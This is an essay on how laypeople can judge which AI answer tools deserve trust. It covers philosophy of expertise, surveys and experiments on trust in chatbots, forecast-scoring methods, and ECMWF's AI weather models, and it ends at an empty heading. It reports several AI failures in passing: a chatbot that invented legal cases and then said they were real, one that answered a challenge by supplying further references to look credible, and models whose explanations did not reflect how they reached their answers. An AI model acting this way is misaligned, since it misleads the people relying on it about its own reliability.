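# How to tell which AI sensemaking tools deserve public trust

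## What it means for an AI tool to deserve trust

A sensemaking tool is an AI system that people use to work out what is true or likely. Chatbots that answer factual questions are the most familiar kind, and others include forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers. People turn to these tools, as they turn to doctors and newspapers, because nobody has the time or training to check everything personally. But someone who asks a question because they do not know the answer will have trouble judging whether the answer they get is good.

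Relying on something means planning on it, perhaps with doubts, as a commuter plans on a timetable. Trust is the attitude of relying on a source without checking each thing it says. A source is trustworthy if that reliance is justified, which for a sensemaking tool means being competent, being honest and signalling its limits on a given kind of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction between trust and trustworthiness. People can trust a source that doesn't deserve it, or fail to trust one that does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each in *What makes a Good Auditor?*: investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease.

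Raising trust is therefore a poor goal. O'Neill said in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," and proposed aiming for trust that people place and refuse intelligently. Whether a campaign to make everyone trust chatbots more did good or harm would depend entirely on how trustworthy the chatbots were.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in the full sense. Annette Baier held that people who trust can be betrayed, whereas someone whose alarm clock breaks is only disappointed. Katherine Hawley argued that trusting someone to do something involves believing that they have a commitment to do it. A man who knows his partner never took on the cooking can therefore rely on her to cook every night without trusting her to. A chatbot has no obvious commitments of its own, but a company that sells it as a source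 of accurate answers arguably has a commitment to provide them. The dispute makes little practical difference, because a wrong drug dose does the same damage whether we call the failure betrayal or disappointment.

### What a layperson can go on

The problem is much older than AI. In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice, without becoming an expert, can have good grounds for believing one of two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field worth using to decide between them. Goldman listed five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

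Arguments help a novice less than one might hope, because the novice usually cannot check the premises. Goldman suggested an indirect test: if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the first probably knows more. He also warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. With language models, this warning applies to most of the evidence, since they write as smoothly when wrong as when right. Research reviewed in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) found that users may take fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when the content is inaccurate. The reasoning a model displays can also mislead. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models wrote plausible explanations for answers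 they had reached in some other way. These problems do not affect arguments whose steps users can check for themselves, because users then no longer depend on the source.

Agreement is trickier, and Goldman's treatment of it is mathematical. Suppose an expert X is four times as likely to assert a claim H if it is true as if it is false. Hearing X assert it should multiply the novice's odds on H by four. A second expert, Y, then multiplies the odds again, by the ratio

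P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H false).

If Y is as good as X and fully independent, the ratio is four and the total is sixteen. If Y follows X just as readily when X is wrong, the ratio is one and Y adds nothing, however reliable it is. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The practical worry still applies to AI tools, because developers train many models on overlapping data and a mistake common in that data can appear in five chatbots at once. Their agreement then deserves far less weight than that of five people who looked into the matter separately.

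Credentials are weaker evidence of trustworthiness for AI models than for people. A doctor who passed the medical exams can usually also tell when a question has no good answer, but a model's high exam score doesn't safely imply the same ability. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark on which models with high scores on standard questions did not reliably detect that the correct answer was missing from the options.

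Evidence of interests also applies well to AI tools, but the relevant interests are those of the people who build, pay for and instruct the tool. Goldman illustrated the influence of interests with a review of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. There is no reason to expect the companies behind AI tools to be immune to such pressure.

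Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best source of evidence about which experts to trust. They suit AI tools better than people, because an evaluator can put a thousand questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, while a juror cannot test an expert witness on a thousand old cases. Their weakness is that a developer can replace the model behind a familiar name, so that the existing record covers the old model's performance and not the new one's.

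*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that judging the speaker instead of the claim reliably leads laypeople to a better justified view when experts conflict. Goldman himself concluded that novices can obtain experts' track records in some cases, but that their position is daunting in many others.

### Being reliable and being recognisable

Even an excellent tool could be of no use to someone who cannot tell it from a bad one. For the philosopher Edward Craig, a good informant on a question believes the truth about it and also has a property, detectable by the inquirer, that goes along with being right. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain, 2004) explains and largely defends this idea. Craig also distinguished informants, who cooperate and understand why someone is asking, from mere sources of information. Whether a chatbot is an informant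 or a mere source may be open to argument, but its users need a detectable sign that it is likely to be right in either case.

Craig later relaxed the requirement so that the inquirer need not be able to detect the property personally, as long as somebody can and passes on a recommendation. Certifiers do roughly this job when they vet sources and publish a grade or seal. MacBain raises an objection to the relaxed requirement, taken from Jonathan Dancy, that the person recommending may be a worse judge than the person asking.

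Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose three properties that people should look for in an AI tool. The first is demonstrable competence, which includes separating established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping answers current as the facts change. The second is falsifiability. The tool should lay out its evidence and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, so that others can show it to be wrong. The third is virtuous conduct, meaning truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge and readiness to revise. They judge conduct by behaviour and leave aside whether a model has beliefs. They add that human experts owe part of their credibility to institutions such as peer review, so a model's own properties are not enough to establish that it deserves trust.

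Karnatak and colleagues, at Oxford, published a different list five months later. They take accuracy as a precondition and add three further conditions:

- **Humility.** The tool communicates the limits of its competence when the user is deciding whether to rely on it.
- **Access.** The user can in practice inspect, question and contest the answer.
- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The tool does not discount what people know, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

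Strength in one quality cannot make up for failure in another. One example of failed humility is the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it answered that they were. An evaluation that checked only first answers would have missed this second failure.

The lists overlap a good deal. Marchal and colleagues' virtuous conduct includes humility, and access serves much the same purpose as falsifiability. The main difference is that Marchal and colleagues assess the tool, while the Oxford group assesses the relation between a particular user and a particular answer. The same answer might therefore warrant reliance from a lawyer with a case database but not from a tenant without one. The injustice condition is the real addition, and a medical test called IatroBench suggests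 that it belongs here, though it could reasonably be classed under fairness. Evaluators gave five models the same clinical facts, sometimes as a patient and sometimes as a physician, and the models gave physicians more complete guidance. A score based on physicians' questions would therefore overstate how complete the guidance is for patients. Neither list comes with a measuring instrument, as Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

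### What ten answers can show

Competence is the easiest of these properties to measure. Suppose two tools write equally well, but on some kind of question Tool A is wrong 2% of the time and Tool B 20% of the time, and errors are independent. An ordinary user, working alone, tries to compare them by asking each one ten questions of that kind.

The exercise is worthless if the user only reads the answers, because the prose is equally good in both. If the user looks up the correct answer every time, the chances of each result are as follows.

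| Wrong answers out of ten | Tool A (errs on 2%) | Tool B (errs on 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 11% |
| 1 | 17% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 30% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 32% |

A user who starts out undecided about which of the two tools they have should be about 88% confident that it is Tool A if it answers ten questions correctly, and about 95% confident that it is Tool B if it gets two of the ten wrong. But in about one in six side-by-side comparisons, Tool B makes no more mistakes than Tool A.

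Real users do not know in advance that the error rate is either 2% or 20%, so ten answers show them much less. At the conventional 95% level, ten correct answers in a row rule out only error rates above about 26%. Showing that a tool errs less than 2% of the time takes 149 correct answers in a row. Tool A would fail to complete that run about 19 times in 20, so in practice an evaluator would use a larger sample and tolerate a few errors. Users also miss some wrong answers. If they notice only half of them, Tool B's chance of looking perfect over ten questions rises from 11% to 35%.

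### Reliable at what?

The example specified "some kind of question" because a tool's error rate can vary by kind of question. Suppose a tool is never wrong on 90% of the questions people ask and wrong 20% of the time on the other, more difficult 10%. Its overall error rate is 2%, so it looks like Tool A, but it performs like Tool B for someone who asks only the difficult questions.

Epistemologists call this the generality problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process in her eyes and brain on that occasion happens only once. Reliability is a tendency, so only a type of process can be reliable. But her process belongs to countless types, such as forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree by leaf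 shape, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the glass), and these types differ widely in reliability. Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a principled way of choosing among them "worse than bleak", and PhilArchive's overview of the debate reports no agreed solution.

An AI tool raises the same difficulty. A chatbot's answer about a child's dose of paracetamol can be described as an output of that chatbot, an answer about medicine, an answer about children's doses, or an answer to a question in Portuguese with web search switched off. A user has to choose one of these descriptions, though they don't need a theory of justification to do so. A narrower description is more relevant to the user's case but covers fewer test results. A claim that a chatbot is 98% accurate therefore means little without the version, the kinds of questions and the test conditions.

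### Ground truth, and what happens to a score

All of this scoring needs ground truth, an independent answer to check the tool's output against. Goldman explained how novices can sometimes get it without becoming experts. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a customer who could not have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell that it now runs. For many questions that people bring to chatbots, such as what caused a war or whether a policy will work, ground truth comes late or experts dispute it. A good score on quiz questions is weak evidence about how the tool handles those. The answer key also has to be independent of the tool. If a similar model wrote it, a match may be no stronger evidence than the agreement of Goldman's follower with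 his leader.

A published score also changes how people behave. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target. O'Neill describes a school assessment system whose incentives were so strong that they distorted the education it was supposed to measure. Suppose an AI test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then adds a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" adds nothing. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will end up with a tool that always guesses. The score rises, but users no longer see the "I don't know" answers that told them when to check. Penalising wrong answers removes this incentive, though developers can still tune a tool to the questions on a known test.

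Few people will test AI tools themselves, so the public has to depend on evidence that others gather. Surveys record whom people trust, but not whether that trust is deserved. Scored forecasts provide track records in Goldman's sense, and weather forecasting has a long one. Accuracy audits grade factual answers, and adversarial tests look for failures that rarely appear in ordinary use. Certifiers give a verdict to people who will never read the underlying results. Disclosing a tool's instructions and ownership can help show whose interests are behind it, though O'Neill warns that information does little for people who cannot use it. Approval from people who usually disagree offers some protection against one-sidedness, and checkable outputs let users verify an answer without trusting its source. Much of this evidence is harder to gather when the tool knows more than the people judging it,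 which AI safety researchers call the problem of scalable oversight. If the judges then use the tool's own answers to show that it is reliable, they face what epistemologists call the bootstrapping problem.

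## Surveys and experiments on what people trust now

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, has surveyed the public about generative AI every year since 2024. Its latest report, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to third-party notes, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), YouGov questioned about 2,000 people per country online between 14 August and 28 September 2026, with quotas for age, gender, region, education and political leaning. Because the sample was not random, the researchers treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless.

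*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), which summarises a report Simon co-wrote, reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. The figure was 76% for advice and 72% for news, and only small minorities expressed distrust.

These are percentages of users. In the six countries that the institute has surveyed since 2024, 18% of people had used AI for factual questions in the past week. If three quarters of them trust the answers, they make up about 14% of the public. People who think chatbots make things up are unlikely to ask them for facts, and so are unlikely to be counted among these users. Simon notes that many people have no clear view on whether to trust AI output, and his co-author Nielsen says that users trust it amid wider public scepticism.

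The trust figures are also averages across nine countries, and trust could differ widely between them. Americans' use of AI, at least, was close to the average, with 35% having used it to get information in the past week, compared with 38% across countries.

When the survey asked why people use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers and 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language. Only 21% said they get more reliable information from AI than from other sources, even though respondents could evidently pick several reasons, since the shares add up to more than 100%. The survey also tested knowledge of AI with 52 true-or-false items. According to the fg-zettelkasten notes, people who knew more about AI were slightly less likely to use and trust it, once the researchers controlled for awareness of the tools. Knowledge of AI's limitations drove the difference.

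Survey results on trust depend heavily on what the survey asks. The Reuters Institute also runs the much larger Digital News Report, which covered 48 markets in 2026. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of active users in that survey trusted AI-generated news. That is 28 points below Simon's figure for people who use AI for news. The countries differ, which could explain some of the gap, but the question may matter too, because people can trust the answers they have received and still distrust "AI-generated news" as a category. In the nine-country survey, only 12% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

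### Whether people look at the sources

Users who trust an answer might still check it, and most chatbots now offer links they can use to do so. Estimates of how many people follow these links vary widely.

| Who | What the figure measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot news users, 48 markets | Say they always or often click through to news sources | 42% |
| Google AI Mode users, UK | Say they would click at least one source | 37% |
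| Google users shown an AI Overview, UK | Say they would click at least one media link | 34% |
| ChatGPT users, UK | Say they would click at least one media link | 26% |
| Google users shown an AI summary, US | Searches in which they clicked a link in the summary | 1% |

The 42% figure comes from the Digital News Report, as reported in The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The Decoder puts regular click-through in the same report at 4%. Both may be right, because 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, and 42% of that group is about 4% of everyone.

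*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes the Ipsos survey behind the three British figures, which covered 1,000 people and was conducted for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results, and AI Mode is its chat-style search. Only the last figure is based on recorded behaviour. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside the AI summary in about one search in a hundred. The groups and tools differ too much for a direct comparison, but people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have. People also don't need to check a source for every search, such as one for the capital of Peru.

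The AOP study also asked about trust in the news brands that an answer cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that trust in the answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the cited source, about 25% when they were neutral about it and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. Reeves takes this to mean that trust in a publisher carries over to the AI tool. The AOP's members would benefit if AI companies believed that, because it strengthens the publishers' case for being paid by those companies. The finding is a correlation, and it may partly reflect that some people are more trusting in general. Even if the effect is real, relying on the brand makes sense only when the answer reports the source faithfully, which many readers will not know unless they click through to it.

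### Cues that raise trust

Unlike surveys, experiments can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the answer it accompanies. Experimenters can show people the same kind of answer with and without the citation.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had participants put questions to a live system built on a commercial chatbot. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were random and unrelated to the question. Participants reported more trust when an answer had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral, 2025), a preregistered experiment on a large, nationally representative US sample, also found that links and citations, even wrong or invented ones, raised trust in AI search results.

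In a third experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions to answer with help from an AI tool. They varied whether the tool's answers came with an explanation, whether the explanation contradicted itself and whether there were sources. Explanations made people rely more on the tool whether it was right or wrong, but sources and contradictions in the explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers. The most likely way to reconcile this with the earlier findings is that sources help people who use them but mislead people who only notice them. Ding and colleagues' result for those who checked is consistent with this, although participants in that study chose for themselves whether to check.

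Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

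As a remedy, Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations to sound hesitant when the model's internal confidence was low and firm when it was high. They took this confidence from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers, which carry some information about whether the answer is right. Participants' estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement is more valuable because it helps people decide which answers to doubt. A blanket warning that "AI can make mistakes" could only correct their average level of trust.

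How an AI phrases its doubt also affects how much people rely on it. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. They seem to have improved because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still relied on them to some extent. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant.

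Expressing uncertainty can bring people's trust in an AI tool closer to its accuracy, but a company that wants to be trusted still has a reason to leave the uncertainty out. Li and Aral tested highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in its statements. It made people less willing to trust and share the results, whether the confidence was high or low.

### Fifteen researchers thinking aloud

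Most of these participants had little at stake. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) reports on people who had more to lose, since researchers have to answer for false citations they publish. The 15 participants, 11 of them doctoral students, each spent 60 to 90 minutes exploring scientific literature while thinking aloud. They used an AI tool of their choice, then Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises papers and answers questions about them.

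Eleven of the 15 participants had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking answers, and a good answer did little to reduce the need to check the next one. Eight repeatedly verified names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes checking the same details more than once. Seven complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed. One participant recalled that ChatGPT, when told a citation did not exist, apologised and supplied more references to appear credible. The same participant had also found a subtler fault, a real citation that had nothing to do with the point.

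All 15 participants also used shortcuts, such as trusting a paper because they knew its author's earlier work. Those shortcuts depend on already knowing the field, and one participant worried that students would have no way to judge whether information applied. Ten participants used AI only for low-stakes tasks, such as getting an overview of a topic.

A study of fifteen volunteers cannot show how common such habits are, and people probably check more carefully when a researcher is listening. The study does show that careful use takes extra work, and a tool that people choose for its speed loses much of its advantage if they have to check each citation twice.

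The researchers also did not score how many errors the participants caught, or how many sound answers they wasted time checking, so it is unclear whether the checking was warranted. Surveys have the same limit, because 75% of users could trust a tool that is nearly always right or one that is wrong a fifth of the time. The experiments with known answers can show whether trust rises and falls with correctness. But the experimenters selected the questions and answers, so these experiments measure users' judgement and not the reliability of any tool on the market.

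### Will the market select reliable tools?

Competition can be expected to make popular tools reliable only if users care about reliability and can detect it, and if companies find that improving accuracy wins more customers than improving appearances. People would then abandon tools that mislead them, and the tools that survived would deserve their popularity.

The 21% figure is weaker evidence against the first premise than it seems, because the survey option compared AI with other sources rather than one chatbot with another. A person could use chatbots because they are quick and still pick the most accurate one, then stop using it if it proves unreliable.

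The premise about detection is more doubtful. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, and an answer that nobody checks is one. Users seldom follow the links, and the experiments suggest that citations and longer explanations raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. That undermines the last premise too. If customers reward both longer explanations and fewer errors, a company under pressure will be tempted to lengthen its explanations, because that costs much less than removing errors.

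Users do notice mistakes, as a defender of the market could reply, but noticing them has not driven people away from chatbots in general. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Yet the share of Americans who get news this way has risen since 2025. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* similarly found that half of Britons use AI every week despite widespread worries about privacy and trust. These users are not necessarily being foolish, since they may discount what they read or have switched to a better chatbot.

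The defender can also point out that even occasional checks can expose a bad tool. If a user properly checks one randomly chosen answer a week for twelve weeks, they have a 93% chance of catching at least one error from Tool B, which errs 20% of the time, but only a 22% chance with Tool A, which errs 2% of the time. Even users who check this rarely could drive Tool B out of business. Checking helps much less when the tools' error rates are closer. If one tool errs 4% of the time and another 6%, the same twelve checks have a 39% chance of catching an error from the first and a 52% chance with the second, so they barely help the user tell which is better, even though the second makes 50% more errors. Markets may therefore be decent at removing terrible tools but poor at ranking the good ones, and a longer answer or a row of links could decide which good tool wins.

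The best reply is that most customers do not need to check anything, because companies that buy AI for thousands of employees can run large tests and reviewers can publish comparisons. Everyone else benefits if they are served the same model. This is plausible for work such as programming, where the buyers have expertise and a failure is often obvious because the program doesn't run. It is less reassuring for questions about history, politics or a patient's symptoms, which a corporate buyer may never test. Even if the reply is right, ordinary users' choices would not be enough by themselves, because someone else would have to measure accuracy and publish the results.

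## How weather forecasts were scored and came to be trusted

Weather forecasting shows what can happen when someone does measure accuracy and publish the results, although it began badly. In 1884 John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, started forecasting whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. He made 2,803 forecasts between March and May and reported success rates above 95%. A newspaper dispatch reproduced in Reshaping the Tornado Belt's *Rochester Tornado Washington Signal Service Response* called his "percentage of verification" gratifying and said that trustworthy warnings might soon follow. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the full results:

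| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Finley did know something, though. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts, about 15 times the overall rate of 1.8%. Gilbert proposed giving credit only for hits beyond those expected from random warnings, which would have scored about 2 of Finley's 28 hits. Finley earned 0.22 out of 1 on this scale. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught (55%), subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which he raised a false alarm (3%) and got 0.52. Always saying "no tornado" earns zero on both measures. The two scores differ so much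 because the measures weigh misses and false alarms differently, so choosing between them was partly a judgement about which mistakes matter.

Part of the trouble was that Finley had to answer yes or no. His "yes" meant a 28% chance and his "no" just under 1%, and people could have used those numbers.

### How to score a probability

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worked out how to score such numbers. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters who knew how their bosses would score them might play the system and announce something other than what they believed. His solution was to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), square it, and average over all the forecasts:

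Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original version also counted the probability of no rain, which doubles every score.) Here is an invented example of ten days' forecasts.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days it rained | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 |
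| 40% | 4 | 1 | 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.84 |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |

The errors add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.09.

To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster's announcement has no effect on the last term, and the first term is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing the probability they believe. Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the size of the gap instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for announcing 30% but only 0.30 for announcing 0%.

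A Brier score means little without a baseline, because rain is easier to predict in a desert. It rained on three of the ten days, and a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.21. The skill score is the proportion by which the forecasts improve on such a baseline:

Skill = 1 − (Brier score / baseline score) = 1 − 0.09/0.21 = 57%.

A skill of zero means the forecasts are no better than quoting the average, and negative skill means they are worse. This baseline has a slight unfair advantage, since nobody knows in advance that it will rain on exactly 30% of the days. Forecasters normally use the long-run average for the place and season instead.

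Finley's forecasts show how much it matters whether a forecaster answers yes or no or gives a probability. If we treat his yes and no as 100% and 0%, their skill is about −90%. If he had known to say 28% and 0.9% instead, the same forecasts would have had a skill of +14%.

### Calibration is only half of it

Murphy, the meteorologist who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. An evaluator first groups the forecasts by stated probability, as in the table above. Then

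Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often it actually rained in each group. It measures calibration, and lower is better. In the example it is (4 × 0.10² + 4 × 0.15² + 2 × 0.10²)/10 = 0.015.
- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between each group's rain frequency and the overall frequency of 30%. It measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and higher is better. Here it is (4 × 0.30² + 4 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.70²)/10 = 0.135.
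- **Uncertainty** depends only on the weather. It is the overall frequency times its complement, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The parts give 0.015 − 0.135 + 0.21 = 0.09, as before. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. Good calibration therefore doesn't prove knowledge, though it does mean people can take the stated numbers at face value.

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting the stated probability on the horizontal axis and how often the event happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The ten forecasts would give points at (10%, 0%), (40%, 25%) and (90%, 100%). None is on the diagonal, but ten days are far too few to judge calibration. For example, if the true chance of rain is 10% on each of four days, all four will stay dry about two times in three.

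### What happened to rain forecasts

Early forecasters were badly overconfident. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. He reported that some early complaints about his scoring method came from disillusionment, because it showed how rarely anyone could forecast rain with confidence.

The Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, scored 12.8 million of these forecasts from three providers, collected at 734 American weather stations between 2008 and 2010. These are the skill scores of the National Weather Service and of The Weather Channel, a commercial cable network and website:

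| | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel |
|---|---|---|
| October–March, 1 day ahead | 47% | 42% |
| October–March, 3 days ahead | 33% | 27% |
| April–September, 1 day ahead | 36% | 33% |
| April–September, 3 days ahead | 22% | 20% |

The comparison slightly favours the official service in the western states, where its forecasts covered an earlier part of the day. But the service also led in the Northeast, where both sets of forecasts covered the same hours. Its calibration was imperfect too, as it tended to understate the chance of rain. Three days ahead in the warm season, its average forecast chance of rain was 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. Some of that gap may exist because the service's website often left out chances below 20% and the researchers counted each blank as zero.

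In an earlier study, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) found the opposite fault in The Weather Channel's forecasts. They examined forecasts for 42 places over 14 months from November 2004. The most common same-day forecast was a 20% chance of rain, but it rained after only 5.5% of those forecasts. With 4,930 such forecasts, chance could explain a deviation of only about 1.5 percentage points. The bias was worst in the warm season, when the average same-day forecast was 26% and it rained 18% of the time.

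Bickel and Kim blamed the way the channel produced its forecasts. Its forecasters changed verbal descriptions such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the probabilities to fit. The software seemed to treat every chance below 30% as equally "dry". A popular alternative explanation is that viewers forgive a forecast of rain that doesn't fall, but not rain they weren't warned about. Brier's proof assumes that forecasters want a good score, but a broadcaster may care more about its viewers. Bickel and Kim's data neither establish this commercial motive nor rule it out.

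There is better evidence that the channel shaped its numbers to suit its audience in another way. It deliberately avoided forecasts of 50%, because it believed people would take them as an admission of ignorance. In fact a 50% chance was more than twice the usual frequency of rain, so it was quite informative. The effect shows up in how often rain followed each of the channel's forecasts in the American Southeast, across 365,282 cases that Bickel and colleagues tabulated for all lead times together:

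| Stated chance | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 7% | 12% | 17% | 32% | 52% | 66% | 48% | 86% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

It rained less often when the channel forecast a 60% chance of rain than when it forecast 40%. Much of this error came from forecasts eight and nine days ahead, which the channel took straight from its computers. These forecasts gave a 60% chance far too often, and nationally they had negative skill, meaning a viewer would have done better with the local average chance of rain.

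A single overall score can hide faults like these. In the 2004–06 data, the misleading 20% forecasts added only about 0.006 to a same-day Brier score of 0.095. Readers have to look at the reliability diagram to see whether events given a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

### How AI weather models got in

Meteorologists already had these methods for scoring forecasts when AI models arrived. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, had long produced its global forecasts by simulating the physics of the atmosphere. The AI models instead learn patterns from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. In 2023, ECMWF began running models from companies including Google DeepMind, Huawei and Nvidia alongside its own and putting their forecasts on its public charts (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI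 models*). These forecasts were experimental, so nobody had to rely on them while the models built up track records.

ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, became operational on 25 February 2025. A version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts, to show the range of possible outcomes, followed on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors in the medium range, up to about two weeks ahead, were typically 5–15% smaller than the physics model's. Its rain forecasts were as accurate as those the physics model issued half a day to a day later. AIFS also placed tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimated their strength, which is a serious fault for anyone deciding whether to evacuate. ECMWF still runs the physics model alongside AIFS.

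Average scores hardly showed one fault in AIFS that a forecaster could see at once on a map. Soon after the launch, the model began to forecast rain day after day at certain fixed spots, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, sometimes under clear skies. ECMWF's staff called it "rain pox". ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a public list of the model's faults, traces it to a false link between soil moisture and rainfall that the model learned in training. In slides on the episode, ECMWF (2026) adds that the fault appeared after an upgrade to the physics model changed the soil-moisture data that AIFS starts from. A retrained version fixed it in July 2025, with about the same overall skill as before.

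A second upgrade caused a different problem in 2026. Before changing the physics model again, ECMWF tested how the new starting data would affect the AI models. Over two months of trial forecasts, GraphCast, Aurora and the existing AIFS all became less accurate, although nobody had altered them. The models that lost accuracy were those whose developers had fine-tuned them on recent ECMWF data, which normally improves forecasts. ECMWF retired the outside models and, on 12 May, launched a version of AIFS fine-tuned partly on the new data. A model's track record can therefore stop being a reliable guide to its accuracy if its input data changes, even when the model stays the same.

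ECMWF's scoring was only partly independent. It checked surface forecasts against weather stations, but it scored upper-air forecasts against its own best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, which comes partly from its physics model. Outsiders can also test the forecasts, as Australia's weather bureau did in *Machine-Learned Forecasting and Post-Processing* (2026). It calibrated AIFS rain forecasts, tested them using Brier scores among other measures, and supported bringing AI models into its own operations. New models still have to start as experimental, including ECMWF's latest, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead and which ECMWF introduced on 4 December in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

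### Did the scoring create the trust?

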